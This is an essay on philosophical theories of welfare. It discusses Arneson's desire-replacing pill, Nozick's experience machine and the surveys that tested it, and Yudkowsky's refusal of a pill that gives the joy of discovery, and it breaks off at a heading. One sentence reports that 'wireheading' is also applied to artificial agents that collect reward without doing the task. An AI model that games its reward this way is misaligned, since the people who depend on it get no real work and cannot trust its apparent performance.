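# Wireheading, Experience Machines and Pills That Change Desires: Parfit, Yudkowsky and Sotala on Whether the Change Is a Gain

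## The thought experiments and the theories of welfare they test

Philosophers have imagined devices that give people any experience they choose, stimulate the brain's reward system, or alter what people want, and have asked whether using one makes someone better off. The cases test theories of welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In a typical case, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagined being offered a pill. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (St. Jules, 2024) presents an altered version, in which Arneson is married to Sam, has close family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. His life is happy and would stay happy. The pill would remove all these desires at once, at no cost, and leave him with a single new one, to know more about the world. He would leave Sam, his friends and his career, live modestly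 on savings or undemanding work, and read science obsessively and contentedly for the rest of his life. Would it be good for him to take the pill?

St. Jules designs the case to remove the easy reasons for refusing the pill. Arneson would gain on every measure based on his own attitudes (the ways in which he cares about things): pleasure, contentment, and how much of what he wants comes true over his lifetime. He would hold no false beliefs about his situation, and afterwards he would not want to go back. In Arneson's original, the new desires were for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and a reader might reject that pill only because the new life seems unworthy. The life of reading science in St. Jules's version is harder to look down on. St. Jules adds that the content of the new desires could be anything, even watching paint dry, but this is disputable because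 the content matters a great deal on one of the main theories of welfare.

### Welfare and the three theories

In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks what would be best for someone and sorts the answers into three kinds of theory that philosophers still use. Parfit writes of "self-interest" and later philosophers mostly of "well-being"; both terms mean welfare. Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, distinguishes this question from whether a life is morally good and whether it is meaningful. A doctor who dies fighting an epidemic may have lived admirably but been worse off for it.

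Heathwood also distinguishes what is good in itself for a person from what is good only as a means. Clean water benefits people and house fires harm them, but only by causing other things, such as health or grief, and one can then ask why those matter. A theory of welfare identifies what is good or bad for people in itself, which is where these explanations end.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. A hot bath after a cold day is good for the bather because she enjoys it. If she feels nothing, it does her good only if it leads to enjoyment later. Parfit doubts that pleasure is one distinctive sensation, because he can find no feeling common to quenching a fierce thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. He proposes that pleasures are experiences a person wants while having them, and pains are experiences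 a person wants to be rid of. He calls this version of hedonism Preference-Hedonism.

Heathwood raises the objection to this view that the hurt of stepping barefoot on a tack seems to belong to the sensation itself, whatever one's attitude to it. Some evidence supports Parfit, since people who take certain drugs report that their sensations are unchanged but that they no longer dislike them, and we would call such a drug a painkiller. Heathwood suggests that the tack's painfulness may be our dislike projected onto a sensation that is neutral in itself. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria, and a Preference-Hedonist has to count the torment as the better state for him. Parfit accepts this but advises against calling the torment "pleasant", which would stretch the word's ordinary meaning.

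Heathwood notes that Parfit later preferred to explain pleasure by liking instead of wanting. The choice matters for wireheading because some neuroscientists think brain stimulation can make an animal crave the current without enjoying it. On any version of hedonism, however, only features of a person's conscious life count, so two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people who live them.

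Desire theory drops that restriction. It is the view that a person's life goes better the more of what they want comes true. If a cook has wanted for years to open her own restaurant, opening it is good for her because she wanted it. A desire is fulfilled when its object, the state of affairs the person wants, comes about, even if the person never knows it has. The word "satisfaction" is misleading here because it suggests a feeling of contentment, which the theory does not require.

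Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. If every desire counts, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. He avoids this result by counting only desires about one's own life, a version he calls the Success Theory. On this theory, people still don't need to know whether their desires have been fulfilled for their lives to go better or worse. An exile who wanted above all to be a good parent has a worse life if his children's lives go wrong through his mistakes, even if he never hears about it, and Parfit argues that it makes no difference if the failures come after the exile's death.

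The restriction may exclude too many desires. Heathwood gives the example of a fan who wants their team to win, and it does. The desire is not about the fan's own life, yet its fulfilment seems good for the fan. He reports that the problem has no generally accepted solution.

Desire theory matters for the imagined devices because it distinguishes getting something from seeming to get it. On this theory, a man who wants not to be deceived is worse off if his friends deceive him successfully, whereas for a hedonist it is enough that he believes they are honest. But desire theory is vulnerable in another way, because one can bring a person's desires into line with the world by changing only the desires.

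Objective list theory holds that some things are good or bad for a person whether or not the person wants them. Suppose a man's colleagues flatter him to his face and mock him behind his back, and he would not mind if he found out. He is still worse off if the objective list counts being deceived as bad. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. A desire theorist may agree that deception is bad for most people, but only because they do not want to be deceived, whereas an objective list theorist thinks its badness is the reason they do not want it.

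The best support for such a list comes from cases of people with strange desires. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. On the Success Theory, counting grass could still be the better life for him, and Parfit allows that we may be unable to accept this. But defenders of the list must appeal directly to claims about what is valuable, whereas defenders of the other two kinds of theory need only appeal to facts about what people do or would prefer. Hybrid theories combine these elements by requiring, for instance, that a person enjoy something worth enjoying. Heathwood suspects that Parfit liked these best.

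Theories of welfare disagree about Arneson's pill. Hedonism implies that taking it is a gain, because the case stipulates more pleasure. So does a desire theory that adds up every fulfilled desire, including those the pill creates. An objective list theorist would have to compare what the two lives contain. In St. Jules's version the answer is not obvious, because Arneson gains a great deal of knowledge but loses his marriage, his friendships and his work. If the new life were filled with sermons and television instead of science, the same theorist could easily reject the pill.

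### The devices compared

Robert Nozick published the best known of these thought experiments, the experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974. Parfit published his example of an addictive drug in 1984. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, explained why he would refuse a pill that gave him the joy of scientific discovery. In 2010 Kaj Sotala, writing on the forum LessWrong, discussed the suggestion that people who refuse such pleasures are mistaken about what they want. In 2024 St. Jules grouped Parfit, Yudkowsky and Sotala together as earlier discussions of cases like Arneson's.

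The scenarios are less alike than that grouping suggests. Yudkowsky's pill supplies a feeling without changing desires, so someone who took it could still want to make real discoveries. St. Jules also describes the earlier scenarios as voluntary, but in Parfit's case another person announces and gives the injection, and Parfit supposes that the recipient would prefer not to have it.

| Device | What it changes | Do the user's beliefs stay true? | Who decides |
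|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine (Nozick) | Experiences, all of them | No; the user takes the simulated life for a real one | The user |
| Discovery pill (Yudkowsky) | One experience, the joy of discovery | Yes, if the user remembers where the joy came from | The user |
| Brain electrode | Reward: the drive to repeat the stimulation, and perhaps pleasure | Yes | Whoever implants it, then the user who works the switch |
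| Addictive drug (Parfit) | Desires: adds a strong new one every morning, which a steady supply fulfils | Yes | Someone else |
| Desire-replacing pill (Arneson, St. Jules) | Desires: removes the old ones and installs others | Yes | The user, or other people in versions where they force it on the user |

People who refuse Nozick's machine may be refusing to live among illusions, but that objection does not apply to the last two devices in the table. If anything is wrong with Arneson's pill, it must be something else. The devices are less distinct in practice than in theory. A person with an electrode might soon want nothing except the current, in which case the device would have changed desires as well as reward. Heathwood describes a "complacency pill" that comes with a new city, new friends and a new career, so the user's surroundings change along with the desires.

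"Wireheading" means producing reward or pleasure directly, originally with an electrode in the brain, instead of through the things that normally cause it. Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg, in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), trace "wirehead" to Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". In the opening scene, reproduced on the book's AbeBooks page, a detective finds an old friend dead in a bare rented room, with a small black cylinder on top of his head and a cord running from it to a wall socket. Niven's term in that scene is "current addict". The entry for *wirehead* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, names no author and gives only a probable derivation, from science-fiction slang for someone addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain. Programmers used the word for hardware enthusiasts and network experts.

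Niven could draw on a real experiment from 1953, in which the psychologist James Olds let rats stimulate their own brains through wires. The fear predates that experiment. Moynihan and Sandberg recount that Olaf Stapledon was writing in the 1930s about skullcaps that brought down a civilisation with illusory ecstasies. They also describe a 1975 philosophy paper that moved from "pleasure helmets" to a "super-pleasure helmet", which could simulate writing a symphony or meeting God and so combined the functions of an electrode and an experience machine. Moynihan and Sandberg also apply "wireheading" to artificial agents that collect reward without doing the task that was supposed to earn it. The word doesn't suit Arneson's pill, because after taking it he gets his satisfaction in the ordinary way, by wanting to learn things and learning them.

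### Four questions about one pill

Arguments about these devices tend to conflate four questions: whether the change is better for the person, whether the person has reason to choose it, whether other people may impose it, and whether it makes the world better. Some moral theories link the answers, but those links need to be argued for.

What a person has reason to choose can differ from what is best for them. A woman who gives her brother a kidney may have excellent reason to do so even though the operation leaves her worse off. Similarly, Arneson could agree that the pill would benefit him but refuse it for Sam's sake. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher who wrote about such pills in 2019, gives another reason to refuse, which St. Jules takes up. Perhaps Arneson owes it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour those attachments. Removing the choice isolates the question of welfare. Arneson imagines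 a friend who swallows such a pill by accident, and asks how we should feel about it for the friend's sake. He answers that, on balance, we should be neither glad nor sad.

Whether a change benefits someone is a separate question from whether others may impose it. A smoker may be better off stopping, but it does not follow that her neighbours may lock up her cigarettes. Many people would object to forcing the pill on Arneson because he has not consented, or because a society that allowed such things would lose the trust on which cooperation depends. St. Jules thinks the practical reasons are good but don't settle whether the pill would be better for Arneson. If it would be, a rule against giving it to him stops others from benefiting him, and St. Jules finds it hard to see the purpose of such a rule.

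Arneson's choice also affects other people. St. Jules proposes counting the losses to Sam and the friends separately, assuming that Arneson's gain is larger, or giving them similar pills. A utilitarian who judges the world by its total welfare can then move from "better for Arneson" to "better overall", and conclude that in principle one should make him take the pill against his will. St. Jules points out that the same reasoning would permit killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. One could accept that the pill is better for Arneson and still resist these conclusions by adding rules about consent or counting indirect effects, but St. Jules denies that it is better for a man who would rather keep the attachments he has.

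## A machine that supplies any experience: Nozick's argument and its tests

The experience machine separates how a life feels from what happens in it. In *The Experience Machine*, a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain through electrodes so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she is floating in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance from a large library that businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. After two years, she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her experiences for the next two. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and what could matter to you apart from how your life feels from the inside.

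Nozick's stipulations remove irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. The user does not know she is in the tank while she is there, so knowing that her experiences are unreal cannot spoil her pleasure. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone used them. He also dismisses the distress of the moments before plugging in as trivial beside a lifetime of bliss.

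Nozick expects people to refuse, for three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, many people want to stay open to some deeper reality, and the machine confines them to a man-made world. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality. The third reason will persuade only readers who think such a reality may exist, but the first two don't depend on it.

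Nozick then considers whether other machines would answer these complaints. He imagines a transformation machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and says that surely nobody would use it to become brave and then climb into the tank. He adds a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. What disturbs him about all these machines is that they live our lives for us, when perhaps what we want is to live them ourselves, in contact with reality. He closes by arguing that until someone can say what matters to people besides experience, and show that it does not apply to animals, nobody can reasonably claim that only animals' feelings limit what we may do to them.

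### What Nozick added in 1989

In *The Examined Life*, Nozick revised the thought experiment so that plugging in lasts for the rest of one's life, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and the user forgets having plugged in. He also narrowed the question to whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, because nothing matters about a life except how it feels. He is not asking whether the machine is preferable to a life of torture, or whether we can know that we are not already in a machine.

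He supports his answer with a case that doesn't involve a machine. Imagine a man who takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. The critics and his friends only pretend to admire his work and snigger behind his back, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, however pleasant it felt. Nozick observes that the man is happy because he believes he is admired and loved, and that he wants this to be true.

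Nozick holds that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore rejects the reading of his argument as an appeal to desire theory. His view is close to an objective list theory, so his target in 1989 is wider than hedonism.

Nozick doesn't object to limited use of the machine, which might teach people something or give them acceptable pleasures. He thinks a machine that gave everyone the same illusion would be less objectionable than a solitary one, though still objectionable. He also argues separately that the total amount of happiness isn't all that matters. Most people, he says, would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets sadder, even if both contained the same total, and would give up some happiness to have the happier ending. A hedonist could accept this by giving weight to the order in which pleasures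 come, so this argument is a weaker objection to hedonism than the machine.

### The argument against hedonism

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs Nozick's argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plugging in would not be best for the person who does it.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for that person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a hedonist has to reject one of them. Premise 2 depends on the stipulation that the machine gives more pleasure than life outside it. Bramble thinks Nozick has no argument for premise 1 and expects readers to find it obvious. On this reading, Nozick's question about whether you would plug in is only meant to help you see that plugging in would not be best for you.

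Fred Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), compares the 1974 passage to a Rorschach test because readers find such different arguments in it. Bramble reports that Feldman doubts it contains this argument. Nozick writes there about what "matters to us" and never mentions welfare, so he seems to be making a claim more about human psychology. Bramble answers that in the 1989 text Nozick asks explicitly about the best life.

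### Objections to premise 1

People may refuse to plug in because they imagine the machine failing. It might break down, zealots might overrun the building, or the scientists might turn evil, and a hedonist has as much reason as anyone to fear these things. Bramble therefore sets the choice aside and asks whether a life in the machine would be best for someone if nothing in fact went wrong. He thinks most people still say no.

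Readers don't always accept the stipulations, however. In one survey that Lorenzo Buscicchi reviews in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of the people who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted them, such as doubts about whether it would work. In another, by Löhr in 2018, failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople, so philosophical training does not seem to help. But it is not always clear what counts as a failure. The first survey attributed the answer that the machine seems "scary or unnatural" to an overactive imagination, and Buscicchi objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

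People may also refuse to plug in because they are concerned for the family they would leave behind, not for themselves. Nozick tried to exclude this explanation by letting everyone plug in, but philosophers in Löhr's survey still gave answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Bramble reports that most commentators think we can still make a judgement about the user's welfare alone. Nozick's example of the deceived artist gives this view some support, because nobody depends on whether the artist is deceived, yet his life seems to have gone badly for him.

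People may also refuse to plug in because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, which psychologists have found in many kinds of decision. In 1994 Adam Kolber reversed the case and asked whether you would leave an experience machine you were already in. If someone would stay in reality and would also stay in the machine, a love of reality can't explain both choices. Bramble says Nozick could accept that bias explains much of our reluctance to plug in, because plugging in would still not seem best for a person. That reply is sound only if the bias affects our choices but not our judgements about what is best.

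A refusal might also show what people value without showing what is good for them. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. Bramble's reconstruction avoids this gap because it never infers premise 1 from anyone's preferences. Buscicchi prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which a great many people care about reality for its own sake because reality is valuable in itself. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, object to this version that reversing or weakening the status quo massively changes people's judgements, so the love of reality is not the best explanation of them. They also say that the large majority for reality disappears when the scenario is clean.

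A more ambitious objection is that premise 1 would seem true even if it were false. Matthew Silverstein argues that our intuitions about welfare reflect our desires, and that we have learned to want contact with reality because people who want it tend to end up happier. Roger Crisp proposes an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters and won food and status.

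Bramble thinks these explanations deserve serious consideration, but he asks how a desire for contact with reality would produce the feeling that such contact is good for people in general. He also asks which intuitions about welfare would survive such explanations. The second question is harder for a hedonist, because evolution presumably also shaped the conviction hedonists rely on, that pleasure is good and pain bad. Bramble also offers his own case as evidence, since he finds premise 1 highly intuitive but very much doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

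### Objections to premise 2

Some critics agree that plugging in would not be best but deny that hedonism implies it would be. Feldman has described a truth-adjusted hedonism, in which a pleasure adds more to a person's welfare if she takes it in something true. The pleasure of having written a novel then counts for less if there is no novel. This avoids Nozick's conclusion, but only by giving up the idea that only how a life feels counts.

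Others take Nozick's remark about suicide literally. To make the illusion convincing, the machine has to erase the user's memory of plugging in, so perhaps the person who wakes up inside is someone else. If so, the machine gives the original user no pleasure. Bramble points out that this cannot fully explain the intuition against plugging in. If someone plugged you in while you slept, there would be no memory to erase, and it would still not seem best for you. Buscicchi regards the worry as another failure to accept the thought experiment's terms, since Nozick plainly means the same person to continue.

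The machine might also be unable to supply certain pleasures, such as those of acting freely. Nozick says in 1989 that a person in the machine would not really make choices. But Bramble suggests that the machine could present its user with better apparent options and leave her to choose among them, and that choosing would require a kind of free will. He has also argued that computers are too crude to give anyone the full pleasures of love and friendship. Buscicchi replies that Nozick stipulates that the machine supplies these pleasures, so the objection applies only to real machines.

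### What people say when asked

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard published a survey that reversed Nozick's question by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells his scenario, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. According to *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides by Weijers (2018), De Brigard put the question to three groups of 24 students. One group learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine. Another learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50 per cent stayed. The third group heard nothing about the life outside.

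Buscicchi reports that 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure comes from the prison group alone, and on almost any theory of welfare it is sensible to prefer a tolerable illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down life outside even though it offered wealth as well as reality, which neither hedonism nor a love of reality would lead us to expect.

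Status quo bias would explain why many people choose to stay in De Brigard's machine, but so might attachment to particular people. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that a person who leaves the machine loses every relationship she has had, whereas Nozick doesn't make clear whether people who plug in lose the experience of their relationships. Smith also criticised De Brigard's small samples of students. In Smith's own survey of a more varied group in two countries, 71 per cent stayed in the machine, against 59 per cent in the most similar of De Brigard's scenarios. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run several of these surveys, concedes that the loss of relationships may exaggerate the effect of status quo bias but thinks a noticeable effect would remain.

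Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to design a scenario that favoured neither side. He surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, and each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. In the scenario meant to be least biased, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and will not remember choosing. Asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else, 54.5 per cent of 77 students chose the machine.

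That is a gain of about 40 points over Nozick's version, but status quo bias accounts for only part of it. In his slides, Weijers attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant factors from the original scenario, 12 to deciding for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the two kinds of life. Deciding for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, since one's own life would not change. Even if both 12-point steps reflect only status quo bias, the other 16 points have a different source. An earlier run in 2011 found a similar 12-point gap between a stranger with a divided past and one with an ordinary past, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

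Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, argues that a majority choosing the machine does not show that most people accept hedonism. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his life outside, so a person could think that reality is good for Boris in itself and still judge that the extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, because many more people gave up the machine for a real life in Monaco than for one in prison. Cosker-Rowland therefore surveyed 81 people recruited online, using a version in which Boris would be equally happy in either life. Seventy-three of them, or 90 per cent, chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

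The survey gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. But Cosker-Rowland had asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who thought so should also have divided roughly evenly between the two options, but the answers were not evenly split.

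Weijers and Nicholls raise a different objection, which they call the freebie problem. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one gives up no pleasure and might bring some other benefit, so even someone strongly inclined to hedonism should choose it. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about hedonism from what people would choose. It is weaker if we ask instead which life contains more welfare, as the philosopher Eden Lin does, because a convinced hedonist should answer "neither" whichever life she would choose. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that moral admiration also influences judgements about welfare, since a real life of achievement helps others and a simulated one does not.

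Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested whether people object to the apparatus by comparing the machine with two less artificial and less invasive offers, an experience pill and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the experience pill. People are used to pills, which may account for some of the rise. But Buscicchi points out that the experience pill changes how its user feels without changing how she perceives the world, so she stays in contact with reality but loses emotions that fit her situation. The pill is therefore more like Yudkowsky's pill for the joy of discovery than Nozick's tank. The result is compatible with Nozick's view, because people seem more willing to accept pleasure when it does not cut them off from the world.

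Weijers's slides report a later survey that separates concern for reality from concern for the people in it. He asked 140 American adults online about a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, including enhanced versions of those they loved, and 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would be out of contact whatever the participant decided. Of this group, 68 per cent thought accepting would be best. Weijers concludes that "reality isn't all that good without family". This counts against the view that people care about reality as such, but it doesn't obviously support hedonism. The simulated friends were already supposed to be more enjoyable than the real ones, and many people turned them down when the real ones were still available.

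| Survey | Who answered | The offer | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2012 survey | 79 students | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2012 survey | 77 students | A stranger with half his life in each, happier in the machine | 54.5% |
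| Cosker-Rowland | 81 people online | A stranger with half his life in each, equally happy in both | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Separate machine and pill scenarios | Machine; experience pill | 29%; 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 slides | 140 people online | Machine, with family and friends still outside | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 slides | 101 people online | Machine, with family and friends already in their own | 68% |

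In the scenario used by Inglis (2021), whose study Buscicchi also describes, the machine provides a constant high like that of heroin instead of a simulated world, and every sentient being is plugged in. Only 5.3 per cent of participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The question was about the world as a whole, so people could answer no and still believe that each user would be well off.

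In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) restates the case for status quo bias, suggests risk aversion as a further influence, and points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. Unlike Nozick's user, however, people in Second Life know they are in a virtual environment and meet other real people there.

### What the surveys can show about welfare

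For decades philosophers treated premise 1 as too obvious to need defending. Weijers lists more than two dozen authors who say or imply that the machine decisively refutes hedonism, or any theory on which only mental states count. The surveys make that confidence hard to sustain. In three versions close to Nozick's own, 16, 29 and 42 per cent of respondents favoured plugging in, and small changes of wording or population may explain the spread. An intuition that varies so much with the details of the case is weaker evidence than a stable one.

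The 54.5 per cent of students who think Boris should plug in may be wrong, so their judgement does not show that the machine is good for anyone. Weijers claims only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. According to Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, hedonists go further and conclude that Nozick's argument fails because the intuition he relied on is not widespread. But an argument from intuition can still persuade people who have the intuition, provided they have checked that it does not come from fear, duty or habit.

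Finding a bias does not show that reality has no value. In De Brigard's reversed case the machine is the status quo, so the bias that may inflate support for reality in Nozick's version may inflate support for the machine here. The wording of the question also matters. De Brigard asked people what they wanted, whereas Weijers and Cosker-Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, which is much closer to a question about welfare. Smith doubts that anyone filling in a form can adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Buscicchi thinks this distance is an advantage, because people judge better when they are not frightened. He is probably right about judging what would be good for someone, but not about predicting what they would do.

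### Whether the machine also troubles desire theory

Most philosophers have assumed that the experience machine is not a problem for desire theory. Most people have desires that can be satisfied only outside the machine, such as the desire to write a novel, so the theory implies that plugging in would make their lives worse.

Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theory too. They raise two objections, and the first closely resembles Nozick's argument against hedonism. Desire theory rules out the machine only because of what people happen to want. Consider a man who cares almost entirely about how his life feels. He likes company but would not mind if it were simulated, and he would be content to feel successful without achieving anything. The machine would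 fulfil most of his desires, and far better than ordinary life could. Desire theory therefore implies that plugging in is best for him. But if life in the machine is poor for most people, it is not clear why it should be excellent for him just because he cares about fewer things.

Such people may exist. In Weijers's survey, 16 per cent of students accepted Nozick's original offer, and Buscicchi notes that desire theory implies that those who want the machine would be better off inside it, contrary to what most people judge. Bramble may be another example. He finds it obvious that plugging in would be bad for him, but if he has no underlying desire for contact with reality, desire theory cannot easily explain why.

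A desire theorist's best reply is to accept the implication and deny that it is embarrassing. Hedonism implies that the novelist should plug in, although she would be giving up what she cares about most. Desire theory implies that someone should plug in only if he knows exactly what the machine is, wants what it offers and wants little else. When we recoil at his choice, we may be imagining ourselves in the tank with our own ambitions thwarted. To insist that he would be missing something, we would have to say that it is good for him to have things he doesn't care about and would never miss. Nozick would say that it is, and he could ask whether we would be content for our children to grow up with such desires. Many parents would not be, but parents want more for their children than welfare, so their unease doesn't settle whether the man is badly off.

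Lowe and Stenberg's other objection is harder to answer this way. They ask whether someone who accepts desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. If a good life is one in which desires are fulfilled, it seems that the novelist could improve hers by ceasing to care about novels and coming to want the machine, which would never disappoint her. A "desire machine" that altered her wants directly would raise the same question without the tank. She can reply that she wants to write, and that losing this ambition would not help her fulfil it. That is a good answer if we judge both lives by her present desires, but if we judge each life by the desires she would have in it, the contented life in the machine may be better.

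## A pill for the joy of discovery: Yudkowsky's refusal

Yudkowsky's pill gives its user the pleasure of making a scientific discovery and leaves the rest of her life unchanged, so it tests whether pleasure is enough without involving a tank or a simulated world. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that such pills would soon replace the joy of real discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that the pills were probably possible but that he would not voluntarily take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than scientific work that it could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Stock seemed surprised, which surprised Yudkowsky.

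Yudkowsky's reason for refusing the pill must be that its user has not discovered anything. He grants Stock's prediction, which rules out the easy objections that the pill would fail or that research would be more enjoyable in the end.

Some commenters on the essay doubted that a pill could do this. One suggested that the user's mind would search for the accomplishment and find nothing. Another noted that some drugs do produce a sense of major discovery, but that it disappears when the drug wears off. This doubt matters because people normally feel the joy of discovery only if they believe they have discovered something. If the pill has to supply that belief too, it is a small experience machine, and people could refuse it just because they don't want to believe something false. Yudkowsky's refusal is more interesting if the pill supplies only the feeling.

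### Whether happiness is the only reason for acting

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake and not only as a means. Yudkowsky argues against people who write as if happiness, one's own or other people's, were the only terminal value, citing Sam Harris's *The End of Faith* as an example. He asks whether we should care about the things that make us happy, apart from the happiness they bring. He admits that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about something else, as legislators did when they outlawed oral sex, but he argues that this shows only that the legislators should have decided that case by happiness.

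Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but it doesn't follow that happiness is their only reason. If it were, it would be hard to explain how anyone could care about another person's happiness, since people would help a friend just to get a warm glow. An act can also have several results that matter. Yudkowsky imagines taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values the relief for its own sake, but he may also want it so that he can finish the post, which may be the more important reason.

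Yudkowsky then argues that to reduce all value to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only result that counts in every decision, a point he says he found in a paper by Sober and Wilson. Showing that happiness plays a part in most decisions, or even that it is the most important result in every decision, is not enough. The reduction would fail if something else counted for its own sake, however slightly, in even one decision.

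The warm-glow argument has a limited target because, as Yudkowsky notes, someone who thinks only happiness matters can still care about other people's happiness. The pill is a better test because it offers more happiness than research does. If Yudkowsky cared only about happiness, and the effects on other people were the same either way, he would have no reason to refuse it. A critic could still say that he has failed to imagine the offer properly, as many people do with Nozick's machine, but he accepts the offer's terms more explicitly than most people surveyed about the machine.

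### Unseen art, the holodeck and the puppet master

To test whether he values discoveries and works of art that nobody enjoys, Yudkowsky imagines a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them, and he finds that he doesn't value it. He can't think of any lifeless object that he would value as an end, and everything he does value involves people and their experiences somewhere. He concludes that his moral intuition requires both an objective and a subjective component "to grant full value". In science, these are a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and the pill would provide the joy without the discovery.

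The word "full" leaves open how much the joy is worth by itself. Let D stand for the value of what someone discovers and J for the joy she feels. If the total value is D × J, the pill is worth nothing however much joy it produces, because D is zero. If the total is J + (D × J), joy has some value of its own, and a strong enough pill could be worth more than a modest discovery. Both formulas give zero for a discovery that nobody enjoys, so the screensaver case fits both. Yudkowsky doesn't say which he accepts. His refusal of even a much more enjoyable pill suggests the first, but he also values the absence of a headache for its own sake, which suggests that feelings have some value by themselves.

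He next considers a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that simulates any surroundings. It would disturb him if people retreated into holodecks and fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", meaning simulated characters with no inner life. He then adds a pill that makes the user forget having entered. The pill would remove the unpleasant thought that the lover isn't real, without making the lover real, and he would still refuse to go in. So the unpleasant thought isn't his only objection. Nozick's stipulation that people in the tank don't know they are there has the same purpose.

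In the last of these cases, two populations end up in exactly the same state of mind, one through its own efforts and the other because a powerful agent adjusted events without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky values the two outcomes differently because he values freedom. Unlike the pill and the holodeck, the agent need not leave anything false in people's surroundings. The second population's friends and discoveries could all be real, but its members would lack control over how they got them.

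### Effort as well as discovery

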